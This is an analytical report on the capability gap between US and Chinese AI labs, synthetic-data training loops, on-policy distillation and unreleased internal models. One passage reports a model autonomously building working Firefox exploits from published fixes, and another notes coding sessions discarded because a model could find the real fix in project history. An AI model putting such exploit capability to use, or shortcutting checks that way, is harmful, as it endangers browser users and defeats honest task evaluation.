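The median of the twelve steps is 2.8 points, and the median time between releases is 2.5 months. The country gap is therefore 1.8 median steps in both points and months. Only two of the twelve steps, those to Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were larger than the country gap.

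The steps between whole-number generations are far larger: 23.8 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, 16.5 from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, and 18.6 from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5. Two people may therefore describe the same 5-point gap differently, one saying that China is less than a generation behind and the other that it is two generations behind.

The size of the gap also depends on which US model is used. The April 2026 gap of 10.7 points is between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Kimi K2.6 was 7.7 points, or fewer than three median steps, behind the standard GPT-5.5.

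If the errors in the two scores were independent, the July gap of 5.2 points would have a 90 percent range of roughly 1 to 9 points. The range is probably narrower, because models take many of the same tests and so share some of the error. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 99 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, although the two are only about 3 points apart. A 5-point gap between countries is therefore very likely real, but the number of steps it equals is approximate. Some of the smallest steps, such as Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, may not have been improvements.

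### The gap since September

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 with an ECI of 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. The 5-point difference between these two US models is about as large as the entire gap between countries in July. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 scored 166 in October, so Anthropic's score rose about 8 points from one model to the next.

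These scores use the statistical method that Epoch AI adopted for the index in November, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. The index's formula can never give exactly 100 percent, so perfect benchmark scores have to be adjusted slightly downward. Tim H (2026) warns in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the size of this adjustment affects the results. It probably matters most for the strongest models, because they have the largest number of perfect scores.

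With those caveats, Kimi K3 is about 17 points behind Fable 5.2. This figure overstates the gap between the countries because it excludes every Chinese model released since August, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. If K3.1 Pro improved on K3 by 6.3 points, as much as K3 improved on K2.6, the gap would be about 10 points. That is between three and four times the median step in the table, but still only slightly larger than the step Anthropic made with Fable 5.2.

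### Flagships and their cheaper siblings

Labs usually sell smaller, cheaper models alongside a flagship. OpenAI released one of these, GPT-5 mini, in August 2025. On the December 2025 scores, it was at 144.2, 5.8 points below GPT-5 and only about 1 point below Qwen3-Max, China's best model at the end of the year.

OpenAI has since released two more model families, each in three sizes. Both times, the best Chinese model available scored between the middle and smallest models. The scores in this table are from September 2026.

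| Date | Flagship | Middle model | Best Chinese model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-5 mini (145.9) | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (144.8) | GPT-5 nano (141.1) |
| 17 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 (156.5) | GPT-5.4 Mini (149.3) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | GPT-5.4 Nano (146.3) |
| 16 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) | GPT-5.6 Terra (158.9) | Kimi K3 (157.3) | GPT-5.6 Luna (156.2) |

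The differences between neighbouring columns are often smaller than the uncertainty, so the exact order could be due to chance. But the overall pattern shows the gap between countries more concretely than version numbers do. China's best model has been about as capable as the cheaper models OpenAI sells alongside its flagship.

Kimi K3 matched Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model, on the ECI, but it cost more than four times as much to run. In Artificial Analysis's July tests, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $0.21 for Luna and $1.04 for Sol. Kimi K3 does better on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where it scored 3 points below Claude Fable 5 and Sol scored 1 point below. scaling01 placed Kimi K3 between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which Anthropic released 12 days apart, so on that measure it was less than one release behind Fable 5.

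The gap between sibling models is smaller at some other labs and larger at others. Gemini 3 Flash is 1.3 points below Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 5 is 5.7 points below Claude Opus 5. The gap between countries in July was between these two figures.

### Gaps between labs in the same country

Averages for countries hide large differences between companies. This table gives each lab's best model in the September 2026 scores.

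| Lab | Country | Best model | ECI | Points behind Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 7.3 |
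| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 14.7 |

At that point, only two US companies had a clear lead over the Chinese labs. Google, xAI and Meta were so close to the three strongest Chinese labs that the six could not be ranked confidently. Google was slightly slower than Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash both passed GPT-5.3 Codex but not GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released in March. Kimi K3 came out 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 5.3 months after it. scaling01 likewise found in July that Google was behind Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index.

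The Chinese labs were further apart than the two countries' leading labs. Moonshot led Z.ai by 5.3 points and MiniMax by 9.6. Release dates may explain some of the difference, since MiniMax-M3 came out six weeks before Kimi K3.

These positions can change within weeks. Mantell and Stewart report that by 23 October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. The gain of about 9 points over Gemini 3.7 Flash put Google back near the frontier, after a September ranking that might have suggested it was no longer competitive.

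Chinese labs make steps of this kind too. Kimi K3 was 6.3 points above Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released less than three months earlier. Before K3, the gap between countries was 8.9 points, measured from Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. K3's release reduced that gap by about two fifths.

### Problems with counting in steps

Version names are marketing choices. GPT-5.1 got a new number but scored slightly below GPT-5. DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro scored 5.9 points above the April version, more than most steps in the table of US flagships, but its name changed only by a date. If OpenAI had skipped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, the country gap would contain fewer steps, with no change in anyone's capabilities.

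More frequent releases also increase the count. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. Between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a new model took the record every 44 days on average.

The same number of steps can represent different lengths of time. When DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024, three US record-holders scored above it (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo). When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, three again scored above it (GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5). China was three record-setting models behind both times, but the oldest of the three was almost 14 months old in the first case and 4.4 months old in the second. Months are therefore the better unit for comparing periods, and steps are mainly useful for showing the scale of a gap at one time.

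The same difference in points can also have different practical effects. In an early version of the index, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 nano at high effort 138.8 points and GPT-5 mini at medium effort 142.0, a difference of roughly one median step. On FrontierMath, nano solved 8 percent of the problems and mini solved 19 percent, more than twice as many. On a test that both models had nearly mastered, their scores would hardly differ.

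Converting points into the length of the tasks that a model can complete is perhaps the most useful way to interpret these gaps. The original rate of one doubling for every 5 points still looks about right, since scaling01 puts the current doubling time for software tasks at around four months, and the frontier gains 4.7 points in that time. At this rate, the July gap between the countries means that the best US model could handle tasks about twice as long as the best Chinese one. The April gap corresponds to a factor of more than four, and a median generation step to a factor of about 1.5.

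A model that trails the leader can still be good enough for some purposes. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months in cybersecurity, or more than two typical release intervals, but it was able to compromise Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users. Bogaart and colleagues describe how Epoch AI researchers gave the model published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. Without human help, it worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. It did not manage the same with Chrome.

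## How labs train new models on data from their own models

Labs now use their existing models to make some of the training data for the next ones. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on post-training (the stages after pre-training), explains why this took a while to catch on. Early models were unreliable, so people had to write the example answers and judge the results. Models of GPT-4's class were the first to do this work well enough; GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 could not. Synthetic data then spread because it made experiments cheaper and much faster.

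### The loop of generating, checking and training

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the core of an internal pipeline. A model generates data from a small set of seed examples, and the lab filters and scores the results. The lab then trains on the remaining data and can repeat the process with the improved model.

The loop needs tasks, preferably ones with answers that a program can check. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi trained a 309-billion-parameter open-weight model on 320,000 agent tasks. Xiaomi took 90,000 coding tasks from real software projects and synthesised the other 230,000: 30,000 in coding, 150,000 in web search and 50,000 in general tool use. For the general tool-use tasks, it also invented the applications that the model had to operate.

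Search questions are easiest to build backwards. The pipeline starts from one entity, follows a chain of facts to others, and writes a question that obscures the details along the way. The lab knows the answer in advance and can make the question harder by lengthening the chain. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its 550-billion-parameter open-weight model, describes the same method with chains of four to eight steps through the database Wikidata.

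Next, the model attempts each task many times. Suppose it solves a task in 5 percent of attempts and the lab samples 64 of them. The chance of at least one correct answer is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{64} \approx 0.962$$

On average, 3.2 of the 64 attempts succeed. A model that nearly always fails at a task can therefore supply good examples of how to do it, provided the lab spends enough compute to generate the failed attempts too. In this case, the lab generates about 20 tokens for every token it keeps. If the success rate were 0.5 percent, 64 attempts would have only a 27 percent chance of producing a correct answer, and the lab would need about 650 attempts to get back to 96 percent.

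Labs then check which attempts succeeded. Code has to pass its tests, a maths answer has to match the known one, and a proof assistant such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof. But an attempt can pass and still be a bad example for training. NVIDIA discards coding sessions in which the model gets stuck in a loop of editing and testing, or spends most of its time reading files. It also discards any session that uses certain commands for reading a project's history or fetching other copies of it, presumably because the model could find the real fix there.

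The lab can use the surviving attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, it updates the model directly from the scores, which also makes failed attempts less likely. Either way, each success in the next round costs less because the model fails less often. If the success rate on the example task rises from 5 to 20 percent, the model fails four times per success instead of 19. It will also occasionally solve some tasks that it never solved before.

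### Pipelines that labs have described

Chinese labs publish more about this than the leading US labs do. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot describes a pipeline for synthesising agent data that drew on more than 3,000 real tools and over 20,000 invented ones, with models playing the users and simulating the tools' replies. Moonshot followed this with reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. It also rewrote text for pre-training. In one experiment, a model trained ten times on the original text scored 23.8 percent on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, while one trained once on each of ten different rewrites scored 28.9 percent.

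DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on V3 describes training the model on answers from an R1-series model that DeepSeek had not yet released. When DeepSeek trained an older model, V2.5, on this data, its score on a set of competition maths problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2 percent. Its average answer also became about twice as long, which made the model more expensive to use. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash on millions of supervised fine-tuning examples, with answers generated by its own specialised models.

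NVIDIA is the best-documented US case. It tested several synthetic datasets by adding each to the last 100 billion tokens or so of a smaller model's pre-training:

| Synthetic data added | Test | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions modelled on public benchmarks | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| Questions modelled on public benchmarks | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 64.8 | 66.6 |
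| Questions about facts in Wikipedia | SimpleQA, as multiple choice | 40.2 | 50.2 |
| Legal texts and questions | LegalBench | 64.6 | 74.7 |

These are large gains for so little data, but some may come from practice with the tests' format. NVIDIA built the first dataset from the training questions of many public benchmarks, but excluded the test questions.

NVIDIA's pipeline also combines data from its own models with data from other developers' models. Although NVIDIA is a US company with more access to chips than almost any other, it trains on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3 wrote many of the questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 acted as the agent in about 370,000 sessions of terminal work, and models from MiniMax and Z.ai generated search sessions.

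Among other US companies, Google trained its small open-weight Gemma 3 models with a larger model as the teacher, according to Hugging Face. There is less evidence about flagship closed models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it stressed its use of synthetic data from earlier models but didn't say how much it used. Anthropic names synthetic data as a source but doesn't describe the pipeline. Both companies probably run loops like the ones above, since the methods are public and work well, but outsiders can't tell how much of a model's improvement comes from them.

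### On-policy distillation

A student model trained on a teacher's finished answers learns only from situations that the teacher got into. When the student later makes a mistake of its own, it ends up in a situation that its training never covered, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers call this exposure bias, and it is worst in long tasks, where errors can build up.

On-policy distillation avoids the problem by having the student write the answers. The teacher then reads each answer and computes how probable it would have found every token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each position. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, write the quantity to minimise as:

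$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_S}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \sum_v \pi_S(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer that the student wrote, and $|y|$ is its length. $\pi_S(v)$ and $\pi_T(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token $v$ at position $t$, after the same preceding text. The inner sum is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. It penalises the student heavily for giving probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher, but only lightly for leaving out some of the likely ones. The student therefore tends to concentrate on the teacher's most likely continuations.

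A cheaper version looks only at the token that the student actually wrote, $y_t$, and treats the difference in log probability as a reward:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t)$$

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.30. If the teacher gives it 0.60, the reward is 0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the reward is −2.71 and the token becomes less likely. The reward is zero where the two agree, so training concentrates on the tokens where the student differs from the teacher.

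Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole answer, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long, and the model has to find out by trial and error which parts mattered. On-policy distillation gives far more information because a larger teacher model scores every token. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba found that this method gave better results than reinforcement learning for the smaller Qwen3 models and took roughly a tenth of the GPU hours. That comparison leaves out the GPU hours used to train the teacher, which Alibaba wanted anyway.

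Scoring an answer takes the teacher model little time because it can process the whole answer in one pass, whereas it would have to write a new one token by token. In Xiaomi's set-up, teachers score finished answers while the student is still writing others, so the scoring adds almost no time.

### Merging specialists into one model

Most labs that published a training recipe in 2026 use on-policy distillation to combine several specialist models into one student model, rather than to shrink a large model. They first train each specialist by reinforcement learning in one area, such as maths or coding. The specialists are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model.

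The reason is that training for one skill often damages another. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls this the see-saw effect. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) tries to get round it in three stages:

1. The lab fine-tunes a base model on a broad set of examples.
2. Separate teams take copies of that model and train each by reinforcement learning in one area, with whatever rewards and settings suit it.
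3. The original fine-tuned model becomes the student. It answers prompts from every area, and for each prompt the matching specialist scores the answer.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the objective as a weighted sum over $N$ specialists $\pi_{E_i}$, where the weights $w_i$ reflect how important each one is:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

DeepSeek used more than ten specialists and entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model. It compared the full distribution over more than 100,000 possible tokens at every position, because it found the one-token version noisy and often unstable in training. Ma and colleagues, most of whom work at Xiaomi, did not have this problem, and in their tests the one-token version did slightly better than a version using the teacher's 64 most likely tokens.

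Ma and colleagues also compared MOPD with the alternatives on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, in maths, instruction following and software engineering. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the student's level before training and 1 is the specialists' level.

| Way of combining skills | Score |
|---|---|
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.33 |
| Reinforcement learning in one area after another | 0.78 |
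| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 0.82 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.86 |
| Reinforcement learning on all areas at once | 0.88 |
| MOPD | 0.94 |

MOPD comes first by a small margin. On the software test, it solved 50.4 percent of 500 problems, against 48.8 percent for mixed reinforcement learning, a difference of eight problems on a test the team ran once. In the two areas where the team gives a figure, MOPD needed 25,000 to 30,000 attempts per area, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 for mixed reinforcement learning. But training the specialists had already taken about as many attempts as mixed reinforcement learning, so the total number of attempts isn't lower.

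Other researchers have found a smaller advantage, or none. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on the specialists' answers, with well-chosen settings, matched MOPD, and merging weights recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on filtered answers can do nearly as well when the specialists have stayed close to the student. *K2-Horizon* merged its specialists' weights instead of distilling them.

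The convenience for a large organisation may matter more than the scores. Teams can work in parallel, and if one specialist's training fails, only that run has to restart. In any case, the method spread quickly:

| Model | Developer | Specialists | How the lab combined them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek (China) | More than 10 | MOPD |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA (US) | More than 10 | MOPD |
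| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | Kuaishou (China) | 5 | MOPD |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage (South Korea) | 12 | MOPD |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 9 | MOPD |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | NVIDIA (US) | 4 | MOPD |
| K2-Horizon 375B | MBZUAI (UAE) | 5 areas | Merging weights, then SFT |

The Kimi K3 entry comes from third-party notes on the model's release, and the entries for Solar and the newer Nemotron come from the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3.5 Super also reserves a 10 percent share for an earlier version of the student, which acts as a teacher to help keep the student from forgetting skills that no specialist covers. Z.ai similarly uses an earlier model for GLM-5 to recover skills lost during successive rounds of reinforcement learning.

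One experiment suggests that a lab's own models make better teachers here than stronger outside ones. Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that is better at maths. On AIME 2026, a competition maths test, the student scored 54.5 percent before any distillation, 65.3 percent with the specialist as teacher, and 51.6 percent with Qwen3-235B. With the version that uses the 64 most likely tokens, training broke down and the score fell to 0.4 percent. The large model assigned low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, so the student received mostly penalties and little guidance.

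Large teachers can still work, since Alibaba used one for the small Qwen3 models. Alibaba first trained its students on the teacher's written answers, which makes a student more like its teacher. Ma and colleagues changed only the teacher, and a similar first step might have helped.

### How a student can surpass its teacher

A student can outperform its teacher because labs train it on answers that are better than the teacher's average output. If it merely imitated the teacher, it could do better only by luck. The teacher in the earlier example solves a task 5 percent of the time, but every answer that passes the check is correct. A student that learns to produce such answers reliably will outperform the teacher. The method fails only on tasks that the teacher never solves, however many attempts it makes.

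A lab can also add a reward that doesn't depend on the teachers. Xiaomi combined the teachers' token scores with a score for whether the final answer was right, so a student could be rewarded for a correct solution that its teacher would not have written. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same addition in the later MiMo-V2.5 as a way to keep the student from being limited by any single teacher.

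The distilled MiMo-V2-Flash beat its best teacher on eight of 12 benchmarks, but by less than a point on six of them. The largest gains were 4.1 points on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and 1.8 points on a competition maths test. It scored 6.3 points below its teacher on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The more important result is probably that one model came close to all the specialists at once, which no single specialist could do.

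The improved student can then be used to train the next teachers. Ma and colleagues trained new maths and instruction specialists from their distilled model and repeated the distillation. The specialists scored 1.03 on the scale above, and the student rose from 0.94 to 0.99, closing about half the gap. They ran only one extra round, so their result doesn't show how long the gains would continue.

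Sometimes the teacher is the same model with more information. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gives its Composer 2.5 model a hint about the desired behaviour, then trains the model to respond the same way without the hint.

A small model trained on synthetic data can outperform a much larger one on a narrow task. *Autodata* (2026) describes an agent that writes and refines training tasks. The researchers used 2,800 of the agent's legal tasks to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. It scored 0.441 on a legal benchmark, compared with 0.404 for a Qwen model about 100 times larger that had no such training. A second small model, trained on the same number of tasks written by a simpler method, scored 0.377. The quality of the tasks therefore determined whether the small model outperformed the large one, at least in this area.

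The best-known case among flagship models is Claude Sonnet's past lead over the larger Opus, which Interconnects attributes to internal distillation. This case is less certain because Anthropic has not documented the distillation.

### What limits the loop

Checking a model's output can take as much effort as generating it. To test whether an agent fixed a bug, the lab needs a working copy of the software in an isolated environment, called a sandbox. Xiaomi's automated system for building sandboxes succeeded 70 percent of the time and ran more than 10,000 of them at once. DeepSeek reports that a single cluster of its machines handles hundreds of thousands of sandboxes.

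When a check has a small error rate, hard tasks end up with the largest share of wrong answers in the data. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer, but also 2 percent of wrong ones. In the example with 64 attempts and a 5 percent success rate, 3.2 correct answers and 1.2 wrong ones pass on average, so 28 percent of the data is wrong. For a task that the model solves half the time, 2 percent is wrong. As a lab moves on to harder tasks, it needs more accurate checks to keep the share of wrong answers from rising.

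For many useful skills, such as writing essays or giving legal advice, no program can check whether an answer is good. Labs instead write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain, and have a model grade answers against it. DeepSeek trained V4 to act as its own grader and reports that this needed only a small amount of human annotation. The risk is that a grader with the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer will approve its mistakes.

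Kimi K2.6 graded the small Autodata models during training and again on the legal benchmark. As a partial check, GPT-5 graded the same benchmark answers. It gave higher marks overall but ranked the models in the same order. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on which of the two graders is used, but both are language models and could share a bias.

Repeated selection can also make the data less varied. Easy tasks produce many more correct answers than hard ones, so a lab that keeps every answer that passes ends up with mostly easy material. Reverse divergence makes this worse by pushing the student towards the teacher's most likely answers. This may be one reason MiMo-V2-Flash lost 3.9 points in creative writing during distillation, though Xiaomi doesn't give a cause.

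The extreme case is model collapse. It became widely known through *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated this for several generations. Each model was worse than the last, and rare content disappeared first.

For example, if you draw 100 samples from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them, and keep repeating this with 100 samples from each new curve, the variance shrinks by an average of 1 percent per round because samples tend to miss the extremes. After 100 rounds, an average of about 37 percent of the original variance remains.

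Model collapse depends on throwing away the real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 percent of the original text in each round, the damage was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the earlier data and added each generation's output to it. They proved that, in a simple linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value if the data accumulates. Their experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

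Besides accumulating data, labs discard bad outputs, which neither experiment did. Collapse is therefore a poor description of what happens in a well-run pipeline. The risk is more serious for unchecked text, so DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated web pages from its pre-training data.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how useful synthetic tasks are compared with real ones. It uses a discount, $\kappa$, where $D_s$ synthetic tasks are equivalent to $\kappa D_s$ real ones. If $\kappa$ were 0.5, a lab with 10,000 real tasks and 10,000 synthetic ones would do as well as a lab with 15,000 real ones. It estimates $\kappa$ for mixtures of up to 16 synthetic tasks per real one, which matters because extra synthetic tasks may add less as they start to resemble each other.

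### Whether these pipelines favour labs with more computing power

Sampling turns computing power into data, but the evidence is mixed on whether the labs with the most chips benefit most, and it varies by stage of the pipeline. *No Second Run* (2026) provides the best evidence against a large advantage. It used small and medium open-weight models, including DeepSeek-Flash and GPT-OSS, to produce 1.1 million agent sessions that passed its checks. The sessions averaged about 91,000 tokens each, or more than 100 billion in total, and the team considered them good enough for pre-training.

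| Part of the pipeline | Evidence for an advantage | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Writing training data | Interconnects reports that Olmo 3 took millions of GPU hours for synthetic data | Small and medium open-weight models wrote the 100 billion tokens in *No Second Run* |
| Reinforcement learning | Generating attempts takes most of the computing, and a rival's outputs can't replace them | Distillation from a larger model cost Alibaba about a tenth as much |
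| Combining specialists | Each specialist needs its own training run, and NVIDIA used 128 nodes of its GB200 chips to distil the specialists into Nemotron 3.5 Super | Only one teacher scores each answer, so Upstage's scoring cost with 12 teachers is the same as with one |
| Checking | DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once | Sandboxes mostly need ordinary processors, which are easier to buy than AI chips |

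A rough calculation suggests that the compute needed to generate the data is a minor obstacle. A model does about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it generates, and about six for each token it trains on. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, had generated all 100 billion tokens, it would have used about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴, nearly 4,000 times as many. Even if the team had discarded 19 of every 20 tokens generated, producing the data would have taken about half a percent as many operations as that pre-training run. Generation uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the true share would be higher, but a lab with enough compute to pre-train a large model also has enough to generate the data.

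Better methods can also make up for some missing chips. Moonshot reported in its Kimi K3 announcement that the model turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. The company credits architecture changes as well as better data and training recipes, so the share of the gain that comes from data is unknown.

Computing power matters much more in reinforcement learning on long, difficult tasks. At 91,000 tokens per session, 64 attempts at one task use 5.8 million tokens, and if only 5 percent succeed, most of those tokens go into failed attempts. A lab with ten times the budget can work on tasks that its model solves a tenth as often. It can also run a larger teacher, including an unreleased one. The advantage of a larger budget is therefore probably largest for skills at the edge of what models can do, and small for those that open-weight models already have.

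## How unreleased models widen the gap and limit copying

Labs often use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before outsiders can. During that time, a private model can write and grade training data and help its owner's researchers build the next model. Rivals can't train on its outputs because they can't query it.

Published gaps compare release dates, so they leave out this head start. The gap between the labs themselves, in months, is:

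$$\text{lab gap} = \text{published gap} + h_L - h_F$$

Here $h_L$ and $h_F$ are how long the leader and the follower hold their models back. If both wait two months, the published gap is right. If the leader waits three and a half months and the follower waits one, and the published gap is four months, the real gap is six and a half.

### How long Anthropic has held models back

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access from 24 February 2026, though perhaps to an earlier version. On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, which used it to look for security flaws in important software. Everyone else had to wait for Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, which came out on 9 June, 105 days after the first internal use.

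Mythos Preview has an estimated ECI of 161, with a 90 percent interval of 158 to 166, according to scaling01's conversion from Anthropic's own index. Fable 5 had an ECI of 160 at the time. scaling01 suspects that Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If so, a follower that trains on Fable 5 is learning only indirectly from Mythos Preview, the model it would rather copy.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) ("Anthropic's strongest Model 4 revealed for the first time") reports that the assessment's appendix lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The newest, Model 4, scored 178.6 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, compared with 174.5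 for the public Claude Opus 5.5.

scaling01 estimates that Anthropic gains 18 to 25 ECI points a year. At that rate the 4.1-point difference is worth two to three months, assuming that points on the two indices are about the same size. Model 4 may have become Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. In that case Anthropic kept it private for ten weeks at most.

### The delay for a follower that copies

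For a follower that depends entirely on copying, the delay after the leader first uses a model is a sum of four terms:

$$D = h_L + c + t + \ell$$

The follower waits for the public release ($h_L$), collects the teacher's outputs ($c$), trains on them ($t$), then tests and launches its own model ($\ell$). The table applies this sequence to Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Only the 105-day figure comes from actual events. The three months for a full training run is an illustrative figure from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and the other numbers are assumptions.

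| Stage | Full training run | Fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use to public release | 105 days | 105 days |
| Data collection | 30 days | 14 days |
| Training | 91 days | 30 days |
| Testing and launch | 14 days | 7 days |
| Total from internal use | 240 days (7.9 months) | 156 days (5.1 months) |
| Total from public release | 135 days (4.4 months) | 51 days (1.7 months) |
| Follower's launch | 22 October 2026 | 30 July 2026 |

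The follower is really 5.1 to 7.9 months behind the leader, although the gap between their release dates is only 1.7 to 4.4 months. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 ECI points a year. At that pace, the leader gains 6 points in 5.1 months and 9 points in 7.9 months, so even a perfect copy would launch 6 to 9 points behind the leader's best internal model.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out, which is too soon even for the faster schedule. K3 therefore probably learned little from Fable 5, though it could have learned from older models. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 148 days after Fable 5, so Moonshot had time to copy it on either schedule, but the timing doesn't show whether it did.

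The sum applies to a follower that only copies. Real followers also make their own progress, and they can overlap the stages, for example by collecting data while an earlier part of training is still running.

### When Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's level

In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trends in ECI scores to estimate when Chinese models would reach 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview. These forward-looking gaps depend on how fast Chinese models improve. scaling01 counted from 7 April. The other two columns use the same central dates but count from first internal use and from the release of Fable 5.

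| Trend | Central date | Months from 24 February | Months from 7 April (90% interval) | Months from 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 9.9 | 8.6 (7.1–10.6) | 6.5 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 10.2 | 8.8 (6.6–12.5) | 6.7 |
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 12.4 | 11.0 (8.7–14.4) | 8.9 |

The central dates can't all be right, because China's best model can't reach a score later than Moonshot's does. scaling01 fitted a separate trend line for each row. The 11-month estimate is best read as what happens if Moonshot and Z.ai don't keep up their recent pace.

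Epoch later scored Kimi K3 about 2 points higher than scaling01 had assumed, which would make the dates earlier. But Fable 5's score has also risen, from 160 to 162.5, and Mythos Preview's would probably rise with it, so the two changes roughly cancel out.

Judging by the newest Chinese models, the forecasts seem to have been about right or slightly too slow. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index 6.9 months after 7 April, just before the 90 percent interval for Moonshot. But Chinese models tend to look stronger on Artificial Analysis's indices than on the ECI, so this isn't a clean test. To match Mythos Preview on the ECI, K3.1 Pro would have to score about 4 to 6 points above K3. This is plausible, since Moonshot's previous step was 6.3 points.

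Meanwhile, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. By the time a Chinese model matched or nearly matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic was already selling a model that scored more than 10 points higher.

### How much AI speeds up research inside the labs

Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview in March 2026, before any of the selected organisations had it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a poll of 130 research staff that month. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

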